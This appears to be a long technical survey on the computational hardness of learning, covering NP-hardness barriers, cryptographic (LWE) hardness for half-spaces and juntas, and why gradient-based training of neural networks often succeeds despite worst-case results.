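The simplest case of the first theorem is a reduction that produces coin-flip labels whenever the formula has no solution. Given the point, the label then has one bit of entropy (uncertainty), and if there is a solution it has none. An all-powerful prover can convince a randomised polynomial-time checker, in a short exchange, which of two samplers has the higher entropy. The prover could therefore convince the checker that a formula has *no* solution. Because satisfiability is NP-complete, this would collapse the polynomial hierarchy.

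These theorems limit how one could prove that P ≠ NP makes learning hard, but they do not show that the implication is false. If one-way functions exist, it is trivially true, because learning is hard anyway. The theorems also leave open reductions that consult the learner in many rounds, choosing each sampler based on earlier answers. But Applebaum and colleagues note that every earlier NP-hardness proof for learning they knew of was of the first kind.

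### Recognising compressible data

We can also use a learner to tell real labels from noise, by training it on half of a sample and testing its rule on the other half. The rule does well if the labels come from a target the learner can learn, but no rule does well if they are coin flips. *On Learning vs. Refutation* shows that, conversely, an algorithm that can tell such labels from coin flips gives a learner.

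Suppose that the algorithm always accepts N points with correct labels and accepts at most half the time if the labels are coin flips. If the first j labels in a list are correct and the others are coin flips, the chance of acceptance goes from at most 1/2 at j = 0 to 1 at j = N. So for some j, one more correct label raises this chance by at least 1/(2N). A learner can predict the label of a new point by putting the point in position j + 1 with a random label, keeping that label if the algorithm accepts the list, and flipping it otherwise. The prediction is right with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(2N), and boosting turns such weak predictions into an accurate rule.

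Labels from a simple target are compressible, while labels chosen by coin flips almost never are. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a description that is 11 or more bits shorter, because there are too few short descriptions. This connects learning to *meta-complexity*, the study of how hard it is to measure the complexity of an object. Its standard problem is to decide whether some program of at most s bits outputs a given string within t steps. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys many results in which an algorithm that only recognises compressible strings, without finding the short programs, is enough to build a learner. In some settings, recognising compressible strings and learning are equivalent.

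Compression problems also appear in the wider question of whether worst-case hardness implies hardness on average. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2021 that if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy is easy on average, on every distribution that an efficient algorithm can sample, then each has a worst-case algorithm that runs in time 2^O(n/log n) on inputs of n bits. The theorem matters for problems with longer certificates than 3-SAT, where n bits can name only about n/log n different variables, so trying every assignment is just as fast.

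The full link would replace 2^O(n/log n) by polynomial time. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the full link holds exactly when an efficient algorithm for an easier version of the compression problem would imply one for a harder version. In both versions, the algorithm must tell strings that have a short program running in t steps from strings that have none even with more time. The easier version allows a polynomial in t for the second kind of string, and the harder one allows only t plus a polynomial in the string's length. The paper also proves that no argument can establish the full link if it would still work when every algorithm had unrestricted access to an arbitrary extra subroutine, which rules out many standard techniques.

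Proving that circuit size is NP-hard to estimate could be a first step. Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues explain in *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) that NP could not be hard in the worst case and easy on average if it were NP-hard to estimate the size of a function's smallest circuit to within a factor of N^c, where N is the length of the function's truth table and c > 0 is a constant. Hirahara showed in 2022 that a problem of this type is NP-hard, but with a much smaller factor, n^o(1). His result does not rule out a learner whose output is polynomially larger than the target.

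Cavalar and colleagues think that proving hardness for learners with unrestricted outputs is currently out of reach. Their own theorem concerns monotone formulas, which use only AND and OR. If the randomised exponential time hypothesis (ETH) holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these formulas by outputting monotone circuits, even circuits slightly larger than any polynomial. That hypothesis is now known to be false. But their reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with v variables into a problem of size about 2^√v, so polynomial-time learning should still be impossible if randomised algorithms for 3-SAT need time 2^(v^0.99).

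### Few examples or little time

The barrier of Applebaum, Barak and Xiao applies to learners that may draw as many examples as they like. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, avoid it by limiting the number of examples. Their theorem provides a class of functions with VC dimension 1, each computed by a small circuit, with these properties:

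- With unlimited time, about 1/ε examples are enough to reach an error rate of ε.
- With about n/ε examples, a fast learner reaches the same error rate.
- Unless RP = NP, no polynomial-time learner can get below a certain constant error rate with only O(log n) examples.

The class contains one function for each logical formula φ. An input consists of a formula and a position i. If the formula is φ, the function outputs the i-th bit of an encoded solution of φ, and on every other input it outputs 0. The solution is the first satisfying assignment in alphabetical order. The encoding is an error-correcting code, so an algorithm can recover the solution even if a small fraction of the bits are wrong. If φ has no solution, the function is 0 everywhere.

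The formula (a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or c) has 101 as its first solution. A toy code that repeats each bit three times encodes this solution as 111000111. The function for this formula therefore outputs 1 when the input is this formula paired with position 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 or 9, and 0 on all other inputs.

The class has VC dimension 1. It cannot label any two inputs in all four possible ways. If the inputs contain different formulas, no function in the class is positive on both. If they contain the same formula, only one function in the class can be positive on either of them, so the class produces at most two of the four labellings.

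A learner needs few examples if it has time to try every assignment. A single positive example reveals φ, and the learner can then search all assignments for the first solution, which gives it the exact function. If it sees no positive example, it outputs the rule that is always 0. This rule has an error rate above ε only if positive examples have probability above ε. For ε = 5%, the chance that 90 examples are all negative in that case is less than 1%.

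The fast learner uses many examples but little time. It outputs a rule that gives 1 on the positive examples it has seen and 0 on every other input. With 100 variables and a code that triples the length, at most 300 inputs are positive, so there are at most 2³⁰⁰ such rules. By the Occam bound, about 4,250 examples are enough for 5% error with 99% confidence.

**Few examples, little time.** Suppose that a fast learner needed only m examples. The following procedure would then decide whether φ has a solution:

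1. Draw m random positions of the encoding.
2. Go through all 2^m ways of labelling these positions, and run the learner on each.
3. Evaluate each resulting rule at every position for φ, decode the string of outputs into an assignment, and check whether that assignment satisfies φ. Answer yes if any of them does.

If φ has a solution, one of the 2^m labellings is correct. With that labelling, the learner receives a correctly labelled random sample, so its rule is probably wrong on only a few positions, and the decoder recovers the solution. If φ has no solution, no assignment passes the check, so the procedure never gives a false yes. When m is O(log n), the number of labellings is polynomial, so RP = NP. The form of the learner's rule does not matter because the procedure only evaluates it.

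This procedure avoids the barrier because its samplers need not match any function in the class. It works only because a small set of guessed labels has a reasonable chance of matching a function in the class. With n/ε examples the class is easy to learn, so the number of guesses must be exponential.

Blanc and colleagues also prove that RP = NP if and only if there is an efficient learner, with a sample proportional to the VC dimension, for every class whose members an algorithm could efficiently list with the help of a solver for NP problems. Pitt and Valiant had observed that RP = NP implies such learners exist, and the new theorem gives the converse.

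The original proof showed a sharper threshold, assuming randomised ETH: a fast learner would need a number of examples proportional to the number of variables v. That proof no longer applies. The same procedure still shows that if randomised algorithms for 3-SAT need time 2^(v^0.99), a fast learner needs about v^0.99 examples.

Like the theorem, Yu and colleagues' conjecture about efficient memorisers limits the number of examples, to about N_D², but doesn't restrict what the learner outputs. The fast learner above is a memoriser. The theorem doesn't settle the conjecture, because N_D counts every weight of the first neuron and is therefore larger than n, and the class is easy to learn with n² examples.

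Longer certificates narrow this gap. For a problem with certificates of length p, the class becomes easy at about p/ε examples. A network can store p labels with about √p parameters, so if p is much larger than n², N_D² is at most about p, ignoring logarithms. But showing hardness up to nearly p examples requires assuming that some NP problem with certificates of length p takes time exponential in p, which is much stronger than P ≠ NP. The new algorithms for 3-SAT do not refute this assumption by themselves, because writing a computation of p steps as a 3-SAT formula takes about p·log p variables, and the extra variables add more running time than the algorithms save.

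### Encryption as a source of hard functions

To rule out fast learners no matter how many examples they see, we need labels that are easy to produce but hard to predict. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in the 1980s that encryption provides such labels. Most of the recent results use Oded Regev's encryption scheme, which relies on *learning with errors* (LWE).

In LWE, the secret is a list s of n numbers modulo q. Each sample consists of a random list a of n numbers and the value b = a·s + e modulo q, where e is a small random error. Without the errors, n independent samples would give n linear equations, and elimination would find s. With the errors, elimination multiplies and adds them until they hide the answer. The LWE assumption is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish such samples from pairs in which b is random too.

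As a toy example, let q = 101 and let the secret be s = (12, 7). For a = (30, 45), a·s = 69 modulo 101, and an error of +1 gives b = 70. For a = (88, 9), a·s = 8 modulo 101, and an error of −2 gives b = 6. The owner of the secret publishes many such pairs (a, b) as a public key.

To encrypt the bit 0, anyone can add up a random selection of the public pairs. The two pairs above add up to a = (17, 54) and b = 76. To encrypt 1, the sender also adds 50, about half of 101, to b, which gives 25 modulo 101. To decrypt, the owner subtracts a·s, which is 77 modulo 101, from b. If b is 76, the result is −1, which is close to 0, so the bit is 0. If b is 25, the result is −52, or 49 modulo 101, which is close to half of 101, so the bit is 1.

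The function that maps a pair (a, b) to its bit is therefore easy to compute for anyone who knows s. It is also hard to learn. An attacker can make any number of correctly labelled training examples by encrypting random bits with the public key. If a learner used them to produce a rule of any form that predicted even 51% of new bits correctly, that rule would partly decrypt other people's messages and so break the scheme. The encryption procedure is the kind of hard-to-reverse sampler that a reduction from an NP-hard problem would need.

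A lattice is the grid of all whole-number combinations of n given vectors. Regev proved that breaking the scheme would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating the shortest vectors of *every* lattice. Random keys are therefore secure as long as no such algorithm exists. This worst-case assumption is not known to follow from P ≠ NP, because the approximation factor is about n^1.5, and researchers do not believe that such a loose approximation is NP-hard.

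### From half-spaces to decision trees

In *Cryptographic Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, Klivans and Sherstov (2006) used Regev's schemes to prove the first hardness results for intersections of half-spaces with no restriction on the learner's output. They write decryption as an intersection of threshold units that receive products of pairs of inputs, with part of the calculation built into a special input distribution. As with the XOR network, treating each product as an input turns the units into half-spaces.

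Adding inputs that the labels ignore then increases n without changing the number of half-spaces. For instance, 10,000 half-spaces are n² when n is 100, but only √n once we add enough unused inputs to make n 10⁸. The theorem therefore covers n^c half-spaces for every constant c > 0. Klivans and Sherstov also extend it to networks with one hidden layer of polynomially many threshold units and a threshold output unit. The NP-hardness theorems of the previous section do not cover these networks.

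In 2014, Amit Daniely, Nati Linial and Shai Shalev-Shwartz introduced another approach, based on random constraints instead of encryption. A random formula with many clauses almost certainly has no solution, but certifying this appears to be hard. If each clause is turned into an example, a learner could help certify that the formula has no solution, using the test described above that compares real labels with coin flips. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz applied this approach to DNFs in 2016. Daniely and Gal Vardi extended the work in 2021 by assuming that local pseudorandom generators exist. Each output bit of such a generator depends on only a few input bits, yet the whole output looks random. Negating a DNF with k terms gives an intersection of k half-spaces, so these results also apply to intersections of half-spaces.

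Most of these proofs use an awkward distribution of inputs. But in 2022 Sitan Chen, Aravind Gollakota, Adam Klivans and Raghu Meka proved a cryptographic hardness result for networks with two hidden ReLU layers and normally distributed (Gaussian) inputs. They refined a method by Daniely and Vardi that turns each input bit into a Gaussian number, using the bit as the sign and choosing the size at random. A few ReLU units can recover the bit unless the number is near zero.

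Tiegel further reduced the number of half-spaces under lattice assumptions. The most recent result is in Vardi's *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (November 2026). A κ-*junta* is a function of n input bits that depends on only κ of them. With n = 1,000 and κ = 10, once we know which ten inputs matter, a table with 1,024 entries describes the function, but there are about 3 × 10²³ sets of ten inputs. The obvious algorithm tries them all and takes time n^O(κ).

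| Hard to learn, whatever the output | Assumption | Result by |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections of n^c half-spaces for any constant c > 0; polynomial-size networks with one hidden layer of threshold units | Lattice problems have no polynomial-time algorithm | Klivans and Sherstov |
| DNFs in which the number of terms grows faster than log n | Certifying that random K-SAT formulas have no solution is hard | Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz |
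| DNFs in which the number of terms grows with n, however slowly | Local pseudorandom generators exist | Daniely and Vardi |
| Networks with two hidden ReLU layers, Gaussian inputs | Cryptographic | Chen and co-authors |
| Intersections in which the number of half-spaces grows faster than log log n | Lattice problems take exponential time, even on quantum computers | Tiegel |
| κ-juntas, if κ grows faster than log log n · log log log n | LWE takes exponential time | Vardi |

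A κ-junta is also a decision tree with at most 2^κ leaves, so trees with far fewer than n leaves are already hard to learn. It is also a DNF with at most 2^κ terms, each of which is a threshold unit, so for κ = log₂ n it is a network with one hidden layer of at most n units, each using at most log₂ n inputs. Under the same assumption, Vardi proves that learning such juntas takes almost as long as the obvious algorithm, with an exponent smaller by a factor of at most about (log log n)². Polynomial-size decision trees are hard to learn even if LWE takes only 2^(n^0.51) time.

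The new 3-SAT algorithms do not contradict the exponential LWE assumption. Vardi sets q = n², so the secret alone takes about 2n·log₂ n bits, and a 3-SAT formula for the problem needs at least that many variables. The algorithms save less than this extra factor of log n.

Intermediate results make the repeated threshold unit of the previous section easy to learn, but they don't always have this effect. Joshi and colleagues prove that when the intermediate results come from two units with different weights but the same final answers, learning can be cryptographically hard again, even if every training example is marked with its source. A learner can easily fit a separate rule to each unit, but it must also work out which rule to apply to a new input, and that choice can be as hard to learn as an encrypted bit.

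### The best algorithms for half-spaces

The algorithm of Alman and colleagues, described in the previous section for two half-spaces, also learns any function of k half-spaces, in time

2^(√n · (log n)^O(k))

The general version looks for a region where every half-space is almost constant, since the label is then almost constant too. Moving far out along a well-guessed random direction makes one half-space almost constant, but repeating this for each half-space in turn fails. The second step keeps only about a 2^(−√n) share of the remaining points, and most of those may be the rare points where the first half-space takes its other value.

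To prevent this, the algorithm moves further out in the first step, which makes the exceptions much rarer. If they still dominate after the second step, many points must lie unusually far from the second boundary. The algorithm then starts again with the second half-space first, and the larger distance makes that half-space easier to fix. Each restart increases the distance, which has a maximum, so the restarts soon end. The factor (log n)^O(k) comes from this recursion. Once k reaches a constant times log n/log log n, the time bound is no better than 2ⁿ.

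For intersections with a margin, Patel and Vempala (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin*, remove most of the dependence on k. If every example is at least a distance ρ from the boundaries, their algorithm takes time about 2^√(n · log(1/ρ) · log k), with a constant in the exponent. It works as follows:

1. Draw many positive examples and a much smaller number M of negative ones.
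2. Choose a random half-space among those that contain all the positive examples and none of the negative ones, if there are any.
3. Label new points outside this half-space negative and guess on the rest. Keep the rule if it is right slightly more than half the time on fresh data, and combine many such rules by boosting.

Some half-space of the target excludes at least 1/k of the negative examples, so with probability at least k^(−M) it excludes all M sampled ones. The margin then ensures that all half-spaces close to it also pass the test in step 2. Half-spaces that exclude almost no negative points rarely pass. The best choice of M is about √(n · log(2/ρ)/log k). For n = 10,000, k = 100 and ρ = 0.01, M is 107 and the algorithm needs about 10²¹⁴ attempts. That is far fewer than 2ⁿ ≈ 10³⁰¹⁰, but still too many to run in practice.

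With many half-spaces, an algorithm much faster than Patel and Vempala's is unlikely. For k up to √n, Tiegel's lattice assumption implies a lower bound of n^(ck/log k) on the running time for some constant c > 0, which is about 2^√n when k = √n. Patel and Vempala's running time matches this bound apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent.

It is still open whether intersections of two half-spaces can be learned in polynomial time on every distribution. No hardness result covers any fixed number of half-spaces when the learner's output is unrestricted, even under cryptographic assumptions. With two half-spaces, a point's label depends only on its position in a certain plane. Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intersections of Two Margin Halfspaces under Factorizable Distributions*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where there is a margin and this position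 is statistically independent of the point's other coordinates.

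## Why does training succeed in practice if the worst case is hard?

People train networks with billions of parameters every day, although no polynomial-time algorithm can always fit a network of three neurons unless P = NP. These facts are compatible because the theorem concerns the worst dataset and a small architecture fixed in advance, but that does not explain why training works as often as it does. Four explanations are common: real data are easier than the worst case, real networks are far larger than the smallest one that fits, training only has to reach a low error, and gradient descent tends to find solutions that predict well. There is some evidence for each, but all four fail on the parity function, a simple rule that gradient descent cannot learn when there are many inputs.

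### Real data and random targets

Lance Fortnow observes in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that good tools now solve or approximate many practical instances of satisfiability, the travelling salesman problem and other NP-complete problems. He treats NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches rather than give up. Fitting a network may also be easier in practice than in the worst case, since photographs look nothing like the datasets that the reductions produce. But nobody has a mathematical description of photographs that would let them prove that fitting them is easy.

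Teacher–student experiments give more direct evidence. One network, the teacher, labels random inputs, and researchers train a second network, the student, on those labels. A student at least as large as the teacher can always fit the labels perfectly, so any failure to do so is a failure of training. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) trained 50 students per teacher on 10,000 random points, each from a different random start, and counted a run as a success only if the loss fell below 10⁻¹⁸.

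With two inputs, students the same size as the teacher succeeded less often as the teacher grew from 2 to 16 hidden neurons. With four hidden neurons, they succeeded more often as the number of inputs, n, grew from 2 to 16. The three-neuron theorem relies on n growing, but on these random targets a larger n made training easier.

The teacher's weights also mattered. Teachers were easiest to learn when their neurons pointed in very different directions, with half adding to the output and half subtracting, and hardest when their neurons pointed in similar directions and all added. Many failed students had a neuron whose boundary had moved outside the data, which left it always off or always linear. Such failures were rarer when the output weights learned faster and the hidden biases learned more slowly. Easy data therefore only partly explain why training succeeds, since gradient descent often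 misses a perfect fit even on random targets of this size.

### Networks larger than the target

Researchers have known since the 1980s that gradient descent solves XOR more easily when the network has more than the two hidden neurons XOR requires. *On Learnability via Gradient Method for Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes a similar experiment with a target network of five hidden neurons, five inputs and 100 examples. A student network with five hidden neurons missed the global optimum, while one with 100 found the target function. Students with five and ten neurons overfitted, but the one with 100 had almost the same loss on new data as on the training data.

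Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, found that students of the target's own size got stuck at a high loss, whereas students four times as wide reliably came close to zero. They then used the wide students to recover a small network:

1. Train several wide students on the same target from different random starts.
2. Group the hidden neurons of all the students by their incoming weights.
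3. Keep the groups that recur across students, and discard neurons that are redundant or cancel one another.

This recovered the target's layers with less than 10% excess neurons. Gradient descent had failed to find these weights when it trained networks of the target's size directly, but it found them by starting from larger networks.

Extra neurons help because a wide student needs only one neuron near each target neuron, and the rest can duplicate those neurons or cancel each other out. Widening a network also increases the number of perfect solutions faster than the number of saddle points created by its symmetries. Sandbrink and colleagues cite earlier work in which perfect solutions begin to outnumber these saddle points at about 1.5 times the target's width. This is consistent with the reductions, where adding one hidden unit or three parameters made every dataset easy to fit. The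 guarantees described earlier for very wide networks are an extreme case of this effect.

However, extra width does not always remove bad local minima. In *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) constructed a target with two inputs and three ReLU neurons for which a bad local minimum exists at every student width from three upwards. Their setting has normally distributed inputs, unlimited data and no biases. Adding a *skip connection*, a set of weights that lead directly from the inputs to the output, removes every bad local minimum with non-negative output weights. This holds when the teacher's output weights are positive, its neurons' directions lie in one plane and the student is at least as wide as the teacher.

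The skip connection helps because ReLU(z) equals |z|/2 + z/2. Without the skip connection, the same weights must match both the absolute-value part and the linear part of the target, and a change that improves one may worsen the other. The skip connection can correct the linear part separately. The theorem shows that a bad minimum exists at every width, but not how often training ends in one.

### Low error instead of an exact optimum

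*Explorations on high dimensional landscapes* gives an early example, from 2014, of training that works without reaching the optimum. A digit classifier with hidden layers of 500 and 300 neurons, called the teacher, supplied the labels for training student networks of several sizes. Every student at least as large as the teacher could have matched those labels perfectly, but stochastic gradient descent did not find such a solution. The teacher mislabelled 211 of 10,000 test images, and a classifier with that error rate can still be useful.

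Tolerating some error does not remove the worst-case hardness, since finding a single threshold unit with 51% accuracy can be NP-hard even when one with 99% accuracy exists. Besides, large networks often fit their training data completely, even when the labels are random.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, measured how long networks take to fit their training data. They trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, on N images from CIFAR-10, with N between 3,125 and 50,000. In one condition they replaced the labels with random ones, and in another the images with random pixels. The number of passes through the data needed to reach 95% training accuracy followed a + b/N. With a fixed batch size, b was between 72,000 and 78,000 in every condition, while a depended on the data. The table uses b = 75,000.

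| Data | a | Passes for 3,125 images | Passes for 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 10.3 | 34 | 12 |
| Random labels | 34.7 | 59 | 36 |
| Random pixels | 29.4 | 53 | 31 |

A network thus needs to see each image fewer times when there are more of them, even if the labels are random. The total number of image presentations is aN + b, so 16 times as many randomly labelled images take only about ten times as many presentations. The width needed to memorise random labels grew roughly as N^0.4, so 16 times the data needed about three times the width. These figures come from one type of network and a narrow range of sizes. When Attri and Guth also increased the batch size and learning rate with N, the networks did not fully memorise the larger sets of random pixels.

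The growth is still far from exponential, as expected given that large networks can be constructed in polynomial time. Networks constructed this way can predict badly, and the networks trained on random labels also predicted badly, with accuracy near chance on new images.

### Does gradient descent choose good solutions?

A large network can fit the same data in many ways, some of which predict badly on new data. Many researchers have looked to gradient descent to explain why training favours the ones that predict well. In several simplified settings, gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights or a large margin.

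In *Deep lifts* (2026), Madhow and Wang study a much cruder learner. It picks a network at random from all those in a large ReLU architecture that fit the data, with every fitting network equally likely. They prove that this learner generalises if a small network can explain the data. The proof compares volumes in the space of all parameters:

1. Suppose that a network of width w and depth d produces the labels. Place it inside a larger network of width W and depth D, and switch off the other neurons with negative biases.
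2. The weights that lead out of a switched-off neuron have no effect, so they can take any value. Only about wWD of the large network's W²D weights need particular values, and even those can vary a little.
3. The networks that behave like the small one therefore fill a share of at least about q^(−wWD) of the parameter space, where q depends on how precisely the constrained weights must be set.
4. A network with an error rate above t fits N random examples with probability at most e^(−tN). Once tN is well above wWD·ln q, the networks that fit but predict badly are a tiny part of all those that fit.

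The error rate is therefore at most about wdWD/N, ignoring constants and logarithms, where the factor d comes from ln q. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, compared with about 100 million in the VC bound for the large network. The learner benefits from the small network without having to find it, which would be NP-hard in general.

The theorem assumes that the weights are bounded, that the labels are correct, and that the small network closely matches the true function on every possible input. An extension allows corrupted labels, but its error bound includes a term of order W times the corrupted share. For W = 1,000, the bound is useless once one label in 1,000 is wrong. Madhow and Wang also acknowledge that nobody could feasibly run this learner. Their result shows that good prediction does not require a special preference in gradient descent, but it does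 not explain how any method finds a fitting network quickly.

Zimmermann and colleagues also found that every active student neuron at a local minimum with non-negative output weights has a weight vector in the span of the teacher neurons' weight vectors. This holds in their setting with or without the skip connection. So if the teacher uses only some of the inputs, a student at such a minimum uses only those inputs, whatever method trained it.

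### Parity, where theory and practice agree

The parity function is the clearest case in which a hardness theorem predicts what happens in training. Each input is 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the inputs in some hidden subset, so it is −1 exactly when an odd number of those inputs are −1. XOR is parity on two inputs.

The accuracy of a wrong guess about the subset gives no clue to the right one. If the hidden subset is {1, 3} and the guess is {1, 2}, the label is x₁x₃ and the prediction is x₁x₂. Their product is x₂x₃, which averages to zero over random inputs, so the prediction is right exactly half the time, even though the guess contains one of the two correct inputs. A guess with 49 of 50 correct inputs would also be right half the time.

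Michael Kearns turned this observation into a theorem about *statistical query* learners. Such a learner never sees individual examples. It can only ask for the average of a function over the data, and the answer is accurate to within a tolerance τ. The part of this average that depends on the hidden subset is a correlation with that subset's parity. If the function takes values between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can change the answer by more than τ, and all the others are consistent with the same answer.

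Each query can therefore rule out at most 1/τ² parities. With n = 100 and τ = 0.001, about the precision of an average over a million examples, each query rules out at most a million of about 10³⁰ parities, so the learner may need about 10²⁴ queries. This bound does not depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption.

Gradient descent on the whole dataset is a learner of this kind, because the gradient is an average over examples. A network of polynomial size therefore cannot learn every parity in polynomially many steps unless its gradients are extremely precise. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) note in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that the theorem does not directly cover stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch of examples at each step. Other researchers have extended the hardness result to batches of moderate size.

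The difficulty comes from using averages rather than from the function itself. Each example gives one linear equation modulo 2 about which inputs belong to the subset, so Gaussian elimination finds the subset in polynomial time from slightly more than n examples. If some labels are wrong, elimination fails for the same reason as in learning with errors.

*Sparse* parities, whose hidden subset has only κ of the n inputs, are small enough to test in experiments. There are about n^κ/κ! possible subsets, and statistical query learners need on the order of n^κ queries. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 network configurations with n = 10, 20 and 30 and κ = 2, 3 and 4. For each configuration, at least one learning rate gave 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials. The number of steps grew like a power of n, with an exponent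 that was roughly proportional to κ and increased for larger n.

Training does not behave like random search, even though the error stays near 50% for a long time and then suddenly drops. Random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, and none of a million runs did. A single ReLU unit with all weights equal to 1, n = 5 and the hidden subset {1, 2} shows how gradients carry information about the subset. Apart from its sign, the gradient for weight i is the average of the label times x_i, counting only examples on which the unit is active.

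- For i = 1, the label times x₁ is x₂, and the average is 3/16.
- For i = 3, it is x₁x₂x₃, and the average is −1/16.

The gradients for inputs 1 and 2 are three times as large as those for the other inputs, so training gradually strengthens the right weights. For a subset of κ inputs, the larger gradients are of order n^(−(κ−1)/2), so distinguishing them from noise takes roughly n^(κ−1) examples, or about 27,000 for n = 30 and κ = 4. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) proves that a variant of gradient descent that uses the signs of the gradients succeeds with batches of about this size, ignoring logarithmic factors, in a number of steps proportional to κ·log n.

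Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, show how a wider network can learn from less precise gradients. About κ neurons can represent a κ-sparse parity once the subset is known, but finding the subset may take many more. If each neuron sums a pool of s inputs instead of all n, the useful gradients are larger, of order s^(−(κ−1)/2). But the network then needs about (n/s)^(κ−1)·log n neurons, so that for each relevant input some pool contains all the other relevant ones.

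With n = 100 and κ = 3, pools of 100 inputs require about 10,000 examples for each gradient. Pools of ten reduce this to about 100 examples but require about 100 times as many neurons, ignoring constants and logarithms. Singh and colleagues prove a matching lower bound on the number of truly different neurons needed, under some restrictions on the learner and the weights. Their experiments, with n from 5 to 11, roughly agree with the predicted growth.

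These results support the explanation that larger networks are easier to train, but the benefit has limits. Barak and colleagues found that training times for n = 40 and κ = 3 levelled off as width increased. Singh and colleagues found that, beyond a certain point, more width still sped up fitting the training data but no longer sped up learning the parity.

### Hard targets without bad local minima

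Furman and colleagues show that a model can have hard targets even if it has no bad local minima where gradient descent could get stuck. Their *tree tensor networks* replace neurons with tables of trainable numbers, arranged in a tree. Each node multiplies the entries of the vectors it receives, weights the products by the entries of its table, and sends the resulting vector up the tree. If 0 is written as (1, 0) and 1 as (0, 1), a table of eight entries can compute XOR. A tree of such nodes computes the parity of all its inputs, and with other tables the tree can skip inputs. These networks can therefore represent every parity, so Kearns's theorem applies to them.

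The main result concerns *minimum-norm* points, which have the smallest sum of squared weights among all settings that compute the same function. If the network can represent the target exactly, every local minimum that is also a minimum-norm point has zero loss. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps stays among the minimum-norm points if it starts at one. From any setting that has positive loss and is not a minimum-norm point, some path reaches a lower loss without the loss ever rising along the way. The theorem requires a network without cycles and squared error averaged over all inputs, and Furman and colleagues give counterexamples when such conditions fail.

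Saddle points remain, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. In these networks they occur only where some table uses less than its full capacity. In the parity example, one such point has every table entry equal to 1/2, so the network gives 0 and 1 equal weight for every input. Moving a small distance from this point can lower the loss by at most a constant times that distance to the power n/2 + 1. For n = 64 the power is 33, so halving the distance divides this limit by more than eight billion. If gradient descent comes close to such a point, it could take an enormous number of steps to leave.

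Furman and colleagues suggest that hard targets are hard to learn because of very flat saddles, but they do not prove it. They analyse one saddle and do not show that training must pass near it. Their example is the parity of all the inputs, which a learner could guess, whereas Kearns's theorem concerns the parity of an unknown subset. Their result does rule out bad local minima as the only source of difficulty. The teacher–student experiments show that ordinary ReLU networks do have bad minima, so both obstacles may matter for them.

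### What a practitioner can expect

The hardness results rule out a general guarantee that training will succeed, most clearly for an exact fit with the smallest possible network. They do not imply that training will fail on a particular dataset. If a small network stops improving, the architecture may be unable to fit the data, or gradient descent may have missed the right weights. No polynomial-time test can always tell these cases apart unless P = NP. Training a larger network and then reducing it often works, but is not guaranteed to reach the smallest size.

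The same applies to tools that search for an architecture. They may find one that predicts well, but none can always find the smallest one that fits the data. Compression has a similar limit, because it is NP-hard even to estimate how many neurons a network with two hidden layers needs to approximate a given function. A method that shrinks a network tenfold may therefore be close to the best possible or very far from it, and no efficient check can always tell which.

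For a few kinds of task, we can expect in advance that training will fail. If the label is a parity of many unknown inputs, or a bit encrypted with a secure scheme, a larger network and more data of the same kind will not help at any feasible scale. Different data may help. For a parity, each example could also list, after each position, the product of the relevant inputs seen so far. Each entry is then either the previous entry or the previous entry times one input, which is a much easier rule to learn.
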